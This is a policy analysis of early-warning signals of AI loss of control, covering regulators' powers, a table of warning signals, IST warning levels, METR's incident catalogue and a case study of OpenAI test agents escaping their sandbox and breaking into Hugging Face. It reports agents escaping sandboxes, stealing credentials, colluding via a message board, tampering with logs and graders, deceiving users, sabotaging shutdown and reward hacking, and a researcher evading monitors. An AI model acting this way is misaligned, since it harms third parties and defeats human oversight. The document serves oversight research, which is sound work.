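# Early-Warning Signals of AI Loss of Control: What Regulators Would See and What Could Stay Hidden

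## Loss of control, warning signals and who is meant to see them

Loss of control occurs when human oversight fails to constrain an AI system that is acting against its developer's or user's intentions. Before such a failure does serious harm, it may leave smaller traces, such as a login the system had no permission to use or missing lines in a log file. Most of these traces are on the computers of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (each law sets its own threshold for the term). Officials therefore need to know who outside the company would find out when a model does something its developer did not intend.

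In the summer of 2026, warning signals often reached only the people a company chose to tell. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that by the end of September Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed testing incidents. That same month, a European Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the Commission's AI Office knew of a security incident at OpenAI called "RubyGems" and was in contact with the company. OpenAI had not filed the formal incident report that EU law provides for, so the AI Office had learned of the incident by other means.

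### How bad does it have to be?

Definitions of loss of control differ mostly over how much harm an event must do, or threaten, before it counts. A 2025 study for the research organisation RAND, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues), defines it as situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with consequences that nobody intended and that could be catastrophic. Under this definition, an event may qualify before any catastrophe happens, but somebody has to judge how far it might have gone.

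Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, written at the evaluation group Apollo Research, grade events by outcome instead. They use two measures: severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun). From these they derive three degrees:

- Deviation: some harm or inconvenience, fairly easy to contain.
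- Bounded loss of control: great damage or suffering, difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control: maximal and permanent harm, such as human extinction.

Only the upper two count as loss of control in their scheme. The threshold between Deviation and the rest comes from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which classified a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once it caused $1 billion in losses (about $1.4 billion adjusted for inflation).

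Stix and colleagues set the threshold this high to match how writers use the term "loss of control". They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four existing definitions of the term. Twelve were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They placed these twelve on a logarithmic scale from 0 (a loss of $1) to 100 (a loss of $550 trillion), on which the $1.4 billion threshold falls at 62. Eight scenarios fell in the Bounded range, four in the Strict range and none below the threshold. Stix and colleagues infer that people who write about loss of control do not mean the kind of AI failure that already happens.

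This is reasonable evidence about usage, but it settles less than the graph suggests. People who write scenarios tend to write about disasters, and the least costly of the twelve came to $30 billion, about twenty times the threshold, so the scenarios do not show where the threshold should be. Stix and colleagues also used the same dollar figure for severity and for persistence, because the literature seldom gave enough detail to separate them. The graph therefore cannot represent an event that is very hard to stop but has so far cost little, which is what an early escape from oversight might look like. Stix and colleagues acknowledge the limits of the proxy and do not treat their boundaries as exact. They add that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", with no clear moment at which it began, and that some contained Deviations may be early warnings of the more serious kinds.

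Official definitions of loss of control vary in breadth. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which most of the relevant companies have signed, describes the risk as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, that covers a good deal of present-day misbehaviour. Stix and colleagues argue against the literal reading because the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market. The International AI Safety Report, a joint assessment by experts from many countries, defines loss of control more narrowly, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal uses a broader definition than the report's, which includes a system that merely acts contrary to its instructions or changes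 its safety constraints without authorisation.

The first half of RAND's definition, the failure of oversight, is the useful part for officials looking for early warnings. The size of the harm is better treated separately, because by the time damage reaches $1.4 billion, it is too late for an early warning.

### From a trace to an incident

Most of the incidents of 2026 involved agents, which are models connected to tools that let them run commands, browse the web or send messages over many steps. Developers often test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate them from other systems and the internet. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act or answer. A human or an automated monitor can read this text, called the chain of thought, as well as the action itself.

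A warning signal is an observable trace suggesting that a model has acted, or would act, beyond its intended oversight. For example, suppose a user tells a coding agent to inspect a company's customer database without changing anything, and the agent tries to delete a table but fails because it lacks permission. The attempt harms nobody, but the failed command stays in a log, perhaps next to the reasoning in which the model planned it.

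Suppose someone had granted the permission by mistake. The deletion goes through, and an engineer restores the table from a backup before any customer notices. This is a near miss, an event in which a model crossed a boundary but caused no harm that counts under the law. Without a backup, the customers lose their records and the event is a harmful incident. Both kinds of event can leave warning signals, which are traces of what happened. One event may leave dozens of traces or none that anybody kept.

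The example resembles a real one. Stix and colleagues cite a coding system that wiped an entire production database although its instructions forbade any changes, and OpenAI's Operator agent, which bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. They class both as Deviation, so even the loss of a company's whole database can fall far short of loss of control as the *Playbook* uses the term.

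In both cases, customers were able to notice the problem. Internal deployment removes that check. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making an AI system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Stix and colleagues expect the most advanced systems to be used first inside the companies that build them, and some never to be released. They think it plausible that companies run such systems with incomplete guardrails and little scrutiny, but acknowledge that there is no public evidence for or against this. That lack of evidence is a problem for regulators, who have no outside information against which to check a company's account.

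Testing does not fully make up for this. Somani and colleagues found no consensus on which warning signs are best, and observed that detection relies on developers' own monitoring and pre-release tests, with limited checking by independent evaluators. Models may also behave differently during tests, possibly because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested.

### Who can demand an answer

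The law can require a developer to report information or give a public body the right to request it. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, can use both. Providers must report serious incidents to it, and a company must tell the Commission if it knows that a model in development will rank among the most advanced. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has also been able to request information, seek access to a model for evaluation, require measures to reduce risk, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It can also have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market.

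These powers apply to companies wherever they are headquartered, and refusing an information request can by itself lead to a fine, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Office can also commission independent evaluations with access to source code. Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes this as one of the most far-reaching powers any government has claimed over frontier AI.

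The AI Office's first tool of choice, according to the Commission, is "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, and it keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, recounts that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after those powers took effect. By mid-October the rules faced their first enforcement test, over incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches in such cases. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was reportable,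 but that future incidents may not be.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* gives the interval as every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. These summaries give officials rare information about internal deployment, but each is the company's own account of its own assessment. Unlike the AI Office, Cal OES has no power under SB 53 to seek access to a model.

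The submissions are confidential, so outsiders will have to rely on a yearly report to the state legislature on the incidents the office has reviewed. The first report is due on 1 January 2027, according to Cal OES's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

The US federal government depends on AI developers' cooperation. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the standards agency NIST, tests models under agreements with their developers. It signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 (MeriTalk, *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*). On 29 September President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).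 According to NIST's page of that name, it sets up voluntary agreements and evaluates "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. An agent that breaks into another firm's servers would presumably fall under cybersecurity, but one that quietly edits its own logs might not fit any of these examples.

Two further American arrangements are also voluntary. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes the first, a framework agreed at the White House in August that allows the government to review frontier models. The second is the accord that six companies signed on 29 September. They agreed to monitor their models, to have an internal team and an outside auditor check the controls, and to make sure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. The reports go to a committee of each company's own board, and Mascellino's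 account of the accord mentions no requirement to pass them to a public body.

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's technology department, is likewise a research organisation rather than a regulator. It gets access to unreleased models by agreement with their developers. It may learn a great deal this way, often more than it would from a form, but a company that has not agreed to give access can refuse without breaking an agreement.

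Legal compulsion also has gaps. A duty to report works only if the developer notices the event and accepts that it qualifies. Officials with a right to request information still need a source that gives them some idea what to ask about.

### Five channels, four questions

A signal can reach a regulator through five channels:

- a mandatory report, which the developer files because a law requires it;
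- a published document, such as a company's safety report on a new model or its own account of an incident;
- an outside evaluation, in which people from another organisation test the model or examine the company's controls;
- outside observation, when a victim, a security researcher or an ordinary user notices something (California's portal accepts reports from the public);
- employee disclosure, when someone inside the company tells an official what the company has not.

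A report or published document can contain only what the developer has found and has chosen, or felt obliged, to disclose. The other channels can reveal what the developer missed or withheld, so they matter more than their modest place in the law might suggest. In July 2025, Somani and colleagues urged governments to consider mandatory reporting and to set up disclosure channels with protection for employees who use them.

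Any signal can then be sorted by asking four questions. Did anything record it? Did anyone recognise it for what it was? Does a law require the developer to report it? Could anyone else have seen it anyway? The questions are in this order because a developer cannot recognise what nobody recorded and will not report what it has not recognised. If the answer to any of the first three is no, a regulator can learn of the signal only if someone outside the developer could have seen it.

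In the database example, the agent's failed command is probably in a log among thousands of harmless permission errors, and whether anyone notices it depends on who or what reads the log. Even if someone does, a law that bases reporting on harm would probably not require a report, and customers would have nothing to notice. An evaluator with access to the logs might find the command, or an employee might mention it. If the records are instead permanently lost, customers will call the same day.

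## What warning signals look like in practice

The eight warning signals below are actions by an agent, such as logging in or editing a file, that can show up in a record. Each sometimes has an innocent explanation.

| Signal | What it looks like in the data | Who has the data first | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | Logins, connections or commands outside what the task allows | Whoever runs the agent; the owner of the system it entered | A misconfigured environment, or a target that seemed to be in scope |
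| Obtaining credentials or lasting access | Searches for passwords; new accounts; processes still running after the task ends | Whoever runs the agent; the service that issued the credentials | The task needed a login and nobody specified which |
| Unsanctioned communication between agents | Messages or files addressed to other agents | Whoever runs the agents; the site that hosts the messages | Ordinary teamwork between agents |
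| Tampering with logs or graders | Missing log entries; edited scoring code; high scores without a working solution | The developer or evaluator running the test | Routine clean-up, or a faulty grader |
| Deceiving users or overseers | Statements that contradict the record of actions; invented results; false identities | The person deceived; the developer, if it keeps transcripts | An honest error |
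| Hiding ability in tests | Better results in ordinary use than in tests | The developer or evaluator | Poor instructions, missing tools or chance |
| Resisting correction or shutdown | Edits to a shutdown script; work that continues after an order to stop | The developer or evaluator | Conflicting instructions |
| A rising rate of boundary-probing during training | More cheating or blocked requests per thousand runs as training goes on | The developer alone | Harder tasks, or a better detector |

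Outsiders may see a signal when an agent enters someone else's system or contacts someone outside the test. The last three signals in the table seldom involve either.

### Ruling out the innocent explanation

The most thorough attempt to separate error from misbehaviour is Anthropic's review of cases in which its own models gained unauthorised access to systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so they might have believed that everything they reached was part of the exercise. To test this, Anthropic replayed the transcripts up to a chosen point, changed the evidence the model saw and let it continue. A model that had made an honest mistake should stop once the evidence shows that it was wrong.

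Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often, which fits a misunderstanding about scope. Claude Mythos 5 reacted differently when Anthropic replayed the moment before it committed to publishing malicious software. With stronger evidence of a real target, the model said the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. It abandoned its original plan every time only when told explicitly that the host was on the public internet. Anthropic acknowledges that each replay began with the model's earlier behaviour already in its context, which may have made the model more likely to continue.

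Investigators can look at what an agent used credentials for and how long it kept them. An agent working on a database may reasonably use a password it finds in the project's files. Mythos 5 used credentials that had leaked from a security company's system to enter that company's live database, although the company had no part in the exercise. Testers can also supply a legitimate login and see whether the agent keeps looking for others.

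Messages between agents are suspicious when the agents were supposed to be working separately. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which one agent left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing platform, offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board during the Hugging Face incident. The content of such messages can show whether agents were dividing up permitted work or helping one another bypass a limit.

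Investigators need a second copy of a log, which the agent cannot change, to detect tampering. They can then see which lines disappeared and whether the agent had a reason to hide them. If the fault is in a grader (a program that scores the model's work), the developer can fix it and rerun the task. An agent that stumbled on the fault should then solve the task properly, whereas one that was looking for shortcuts may find another. An official can learn little from a single instance of cheating because cheating is so common. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

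In deception, unlike error, the model had reason to know its statement was false. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes how the coding assistant that wiped a production database then created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly told its user that the data could not be restored. The claim about restoring the data could have been a mistake, but thousands of fake records made to pass validation checks are much harder to explain that way.

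Investigators can also interrupt a transcript and question the model, though the answers depend on how they ask. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when the question came as a private note that operators would not read.

A low test score may mean that the model lacks an ability or that it held back. Testers can remove the cues that identify the task as a test while keeping it equally hard. If the score rises, lack of ability does not fully explain the earlier result. Testers can also improve the instructions and tools to rule out a poorly run test as the cause.

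Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe experiments by the research group Palisade in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. Palisade then told models more plainly that shutdown took priority over the task. Sabotage became less frequent but did not disappear in some models, so unclear instructions explained only part of the behavior.

Boundary-probing during training is the hardest signal for outsiders to check, because the developer holds all the data. A rising count means little if the tasks or the detector changed during training, so the developer has to run the same tests, with the same detector, on versions of the model saved at different stages. Anthropic did something similar when it looked for the source of Mythos 5's tendency to explain away evidence. It found examples in training transcripts, but the rate did not increase as training went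 on, which suggests that the training tasks were not directly rewarding the habit.

### The IST indicators and warning levels

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take their method, called indications and warning, from intelligence work. During the Cold War, US analysts used it to watch for preparations such as troop deployments before an attack came. In the IST version, an indicator is a behaviour that could signal progress towards loss of control, and an indication is a documented case of it. There are seven indicators:

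- Scheming: covertly pursuing other goals while appearing to comply. Signs include gaps in the chain of thought and invented justifications.
- Manipulation: exploiting vulnerable users, or working with other AI systems to gain access or escape controls.
- Deception: creating false beliefs. Signs include outputs that differ between tests and real use.
- Self-preservation: avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement, for example by concealing errors or returning to old behaviour after a safety update.
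- Unauthorised resource acquisition: seeking access, permissions or human help beyond the agent's limits. Signs include unexpected network connections and unusual permission requests.
- Goal misgeneralisation: competently pursuing the wrong goal, which looks right in training and fails in new situations.
- Model and behaviour drift: a gradual decline in truthfulness or compliance with safety rules.

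The seven overlap heavily with the eight signals in the table, but some are causes, while the table lists the traces they would leave. Unauthorised resource acquisition is fairly easy to look for in a log. Scheming is much harder to detect because a gap in the chain of thought can have other causes. Anthropic notes that models do not always state everything that influences them.

IST also proposes a scale with a baseline and five warning levels above it. On this scale, "production" means real use rather than research or testing.

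- Level 0: nobody has observed any indications.
- Level 1 (low): indications appear only in research or controlled tests.
- Level 2 (medium): several research findings point to the same indicator, or isolated incidents occur in production.
- Level 3 (high): production incidents form a consistent pattern, two or more indicators occur together, or the behaviour becomes more frequent or sophisticated.
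- Level 4 (severe): production incidents are widespread, three or more indicators converge in one case, a system strategically conceals what it does, or measurable harm occurs.
- Level 5 (emergency): control mechanisms are fundamentally compromised, corrective measures do not work and there is harm on a large scale.

The scale is hard to apply to a severe signal that occurs once, inside a laboratory, as in AISI's July incident. The most serious activity came from an agent running Mythos 5, which tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created false identities to put pressure on the project's maintainer, and when somebody challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. This plausibly combines deception, manipulation, unauthorised resource acquisition and concealment, which points to Level 4, even though the controlled evaluation setting points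 to Level 1.

The Institute for Security and Technology's own *Q&A* (2026) on the scale leads to yet another answer. In it, Verma says the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. AISI ended every run within an hour of its first alert, so the incident would stay at Level 3 or below. But the agents had been active since 25 July, three days before that alert, and a rating based on reversibility depends partly on how soon somebody notices.

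Part of the problem is that the wording of Level 4 leaves it unclear whether an event must meet all of the conditions or only one. If all are required, no single laboratory event can qualify, however alarming. If one is enough, the database deletion already qualified in 2025 because it did measurable harm, even though it was also an isolated production incident, which belongs at Level 2.

This may have happened because Tkeshelashvili and colleagues drew on both Britain's terrorism threat levels, which describe the danger to a whole country, and a US scheme for grading individual cyber incidents. The IST levels work better as a description of the whole field, which can remain at "low" while one laboratory has a very serious problem. For individual events, a regulator would do better to record severity, setting and repetition separately, so that a severe event gets attention the first time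 it happens. Internal deployment needs its own entry under setting, because a model that does real work internally for its developer doesn't fit neatly into either "research" or "production".

### METR's 44 incidents

The best-known collection of such events comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. It published its Frontier Risk Report in May 2026, after Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given it access to their most capable internal models and some unpublished information. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the main conclusion that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

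METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases so far in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. Eighteen came from METR's own tests of what models can do, 21 from Anthropic's system cards (the safety reports it publishes with new models), and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared the remaining two anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and it believes that most of the 24 publicly documented cases happened during real use.

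METR scored every incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its limits) and deception (the steps it took to avoid detection or hide what it had done). The incidents include agents escaping sandboxes, gaining higher permissions and fabricating results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In 25 cases the agent combined overreach with deception, and in five it took active steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, and concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents.

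That conclusion is less reassuring because the catalogue can contain only incidents that somebody noticed. An agent that had erased the evidence of its actions would not appear in it. METR acknowledges that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

METR also tested monitoring directly by having one of its researchers work inside Anthropic and act as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. Those monitors did not cover the researcher's notes and brainstorming, which would have revealed the attempt almost immediately. METR infers that current models would find it very hard to do the same, because their reasoning can be monitored.

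The catalogue also cannot show how often such behaviour occurs, because METR does not know how many runs produced the 44 incidents. METR also favoured striking cases. It had found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and kept the 18 that seemed most interesting after a quick review. Almost half of the catalogue comes from Anthropic's system cards, while the public documents contributed nothing on Google or Meta. This may be because Anthropic's models misbehave more or because the company publishes more. A regulator who ranked companies by known incidents could therefore penalise the most open one.

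### Dangerous intent or badly built tasks?

Many of the best-documented cases come from tests that went wrong, and sceptics largely blame the tests. Willison (2026), a software developer, wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies" while running models with their safety filters off. On his account, the incident was mainly the institute's mistake, and AISI's own account partly supports this view. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within its limits. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks probably do push models towards forbidden methods.

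But some agents behaved the same way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. The model mattered too. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI reported one such run out of 35 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and none in the 44 runs of the other five models. Some of those models may have lacked the skill to try, which weakens the comparison, but a badly built test alone would not produce so large a difference.

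AISI's researchers later recreated the situation in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar problems, though less prominently. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of failed alignment even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation.

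The evidence so far fits models that pursue an assigned task with too little regard for who gets hurt. It does not show that the models wanted power or freedom. In its own four incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. METR found that agents routinely deceived or overreached on hard tasks, but it knew of none that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

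Even so, gaming a badly built task may be harmful. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave a model information about how to cheat and then trained it on real coding tasks. When the model learned to cheat, its misalignment scores rose sharply on every test, and it went on to sabotage safety research, although nobody had trained it to. Because the researchers supplied the information about cheating, the experiment is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training, but it suggests that badly built tasks can help produce the intent that sceptics see no sign of.

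Regulators have reasons to want the signal whether the test or the model was at fault. The software maintainer in AISI's incident faced the same fake accounts whatever the agent's motive was. The two explanations also call for different repairs, and officials can ask which one the developer made only if they hear of the event. If the test was at fault, the developer needs better isolation and monitoring. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the lack of monitoring was the common failure in the summer's incidents. If the model was at fault, better isolation will not stop it from behaving the same way elsewhere. AISI (2026) points out that this is a growing concern now that models carry out long tasks without supervision.

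Finding the motive also takes time. METR told companies that a full investigation could last weeks or months, according to The Decoder, because outside researchers would need to rerun the models, interview staff and search the training data. On 30 July, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures because the models had repeatedly called the internet a simulation. It later withdrew that interpretation and said it should not have made such strong claims based on what the model said it believed. If the law had exempted operational failures from reporting, Anthropic could in good faith have left out all three incidents in July.

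## A worked case: the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill got out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI, Hugging Face and a team of outside investigators have published accounts of the incident, so we can date most of the warning signals and work out who knew about them at the time.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to use a specified software flaw to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, and OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. The agents installed software through Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog that OpenAI ran on its own servers. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model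 that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers had no access to the research model, so until its agents reached the internet, only OpenAI could have noticed anything.

### From the first file to disclosure

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's 26 August technical report. The last column shows the number of days from each date until OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

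| Date (2026) | Event | Who knew at the time | Days to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes an unexpected file to Artifactory | Nobody, as far as OpenAI's account shows | 92 |
| 12 May | An agent posts the first message to other agents | Nobody, as far as OpenAI's account shows | 70 |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission | An internal team at OpenAI, at about that time | 56 |
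| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; the test run continues | OpenAI's on-call responders | 24 |
| 5 July | Responders discover that someone has administrator-level control of Artifactory | OpenAI's incident responders | 16 |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests | OpenAI's responders, though their leaders had not grasped the role of the message board | 14 |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects the intrusion and shuts the agents out | 10 to 8 |
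| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes a notice | The public and law enforcement, but not whose agents they were | 5 |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert | OpenAI's responders, who see no link to Hugging Face yet | 2 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in | OpenAI and Hugging Face | 1 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | Everyone | 0 |

The delay before OpenAI's disclosure depends on where the count starts. It was 92 days from the first file, but nobody could reasonably have raised an alarm over one stray file. The 56 days from 26 May matter more, because by then people at OpenAI had seen forbidden behaviour. That figure is approximate, since OpenAI dates their observation only to "around the same time". The delay was 24 days from the June alert and 16 days from the discovery of the compromise on 5 July.

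An official who wants to prevent harm will care more about the time left before the break-in began on 11 July. There were 46 days left in late May, 14 at the time of the June alert and six on 5 July.

### What the early signals looked like

The earliest signals came from ordinary training tasks. OpenAI lists the file of 20 April without explaining what the agent was doing, and begins its narrative on 8 May. That day, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it could not open them because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried to get out through Artifactory, failed and left a file behind.

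Four days later, an agent that needed a missing protein database left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. By 13 May, others had found such notes and were adding their own, using Artifactory as a message board. They posted with the login details OpenAI had given them for installing software, so their activity would have looked much like normal use to a security tool.

The events of 26 May were harder to explain away. Agents got onto the internet by exploiting a flaw in Artifactory, partly with information from the message board. An internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the board. OpenAI does not identify the team or say whom the team told.

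On the same day, agents in an unrelated research workload wrote files to Hugging Face using login tokens that some of its users had left exposed online. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in, but its agents were already using strangers' accounts at the same company more than six weeks earlier. Hugging Face could in principle have seen this activity, but an agent with a valid token looks like the token's owner.

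On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator access to Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool picked up what looked like a scan of OpenAI's internal network. Responders traced it to the ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

OpenAI gives no reason for that advice. One plausible reason is that people expect a hacking test to look like hacking, so they can easily explain away an alert during one as innocent. But the responders had already learned that the activity extended beyond the sandboxes and that agents meant to work alone were communicating.

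The agents' heavy use of Artifactory made it crash late on 4 July. Responders investigating the next day found an unauthorised user account, unauthorised storage areas and altered settings. They took the service offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. On 6 July, OpenAI reported one of the flaws to JFrog. According to the published record, JFrog was the first outsider to hear about any part of the affair, but OpenAI's report may not have mentioned that an AI agent found the flaw.

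OpenAI then switched to a rebuilt version of Artifactory. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary OpenAI published with the technical report, notes that the rebuild also cleared the message board. OpenAI did not intend this. The leaders of the response did not realise that the board existed or why it mattered, although responders had described it eight days earlier and another team had seen it in May. Tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July, and they had a new message board later that day.

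Staff treated the compromise as a security fault, so they closed the hole and removed the intruder's access. That is a sensible response to a human intruder, who then has to find another way in. But this intruder came from OpenAI's own test, which the company restarted the next day with models that had learned to look for such holes. OpenAI later acknowledged a similar mistake about the break-in itself, writing in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident "primarily as a security issue".

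OpenAI's two publications of 26 August differ on how serious the missed signals were. According to the technical report, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the summary says they "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* is blunter, saying the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". "Missed" fits the mid-May notes but not 27 June, when staff saw the signal, investigated it and decided that the run could go on.

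### The victim knew first

On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and posted them to the message board. Over the next three days, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, collected credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling a single process to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

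Hugging Face noticed the break-in because its AI-assisted monitoring connected several odd events. It then used an AI model to work through more than 17,000 recorded actions, which took hours instead of the usual days. By 13 July, the company had shut the agents out.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, stated that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the entire attack. The company did not know which model was behind it, but suggested either a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its safeguards or an openly available model without any. Both guesses imply a human attacker, and nobody outside OpenAI had much reason to suspect a developer's own test. Hugging Face had also reported the attack to law enforcement. According to The Decoder, the company contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible.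 In the published record, Hugging Face's report to law enforcement is therefore the first time any officials heard of the incident.

OpenAI got in touch with Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe.

Two days later, an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own research systems led the company to discover what had happened at Hugging Face. This attack had not contributed to that break-in. The monitoring tool raised the alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began to stop the test runs at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors.

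On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own clean-up. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its investigation, so it might eventually have identified OpenAI without help. But if the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after 13 July, OpenAI would not have received the alert that started its own investigation.

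The first public statement, on 21 July, gave a more flattering impression. Directly after describing the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". A reader would reasonably conclude that OpenAI had caught the attack itself. OpenAI did not mention the team that noticed forbidden behaviour in May, the alert in June or the compromise in July.

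Those details came out later, under some pressure. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions about the incident because the company was still investigating. OpenAI described the message board on 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference. Its report of 26 August described the June alert, 60 days after it occurred, and the internal team's observation, about three months after it was made. An official who wanted the warning signals, rather than news of the damage, would have waited much longer than the table suggests.

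### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier caused by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Some tasks were impossible, the research model was trained to be highly persistent, and messages between agents drew them away from their original goals.

There is good evidence for the first two factors. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents also became more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI allowed them to reason, and some were allowed to reason for far longer than any customer's agent would be.

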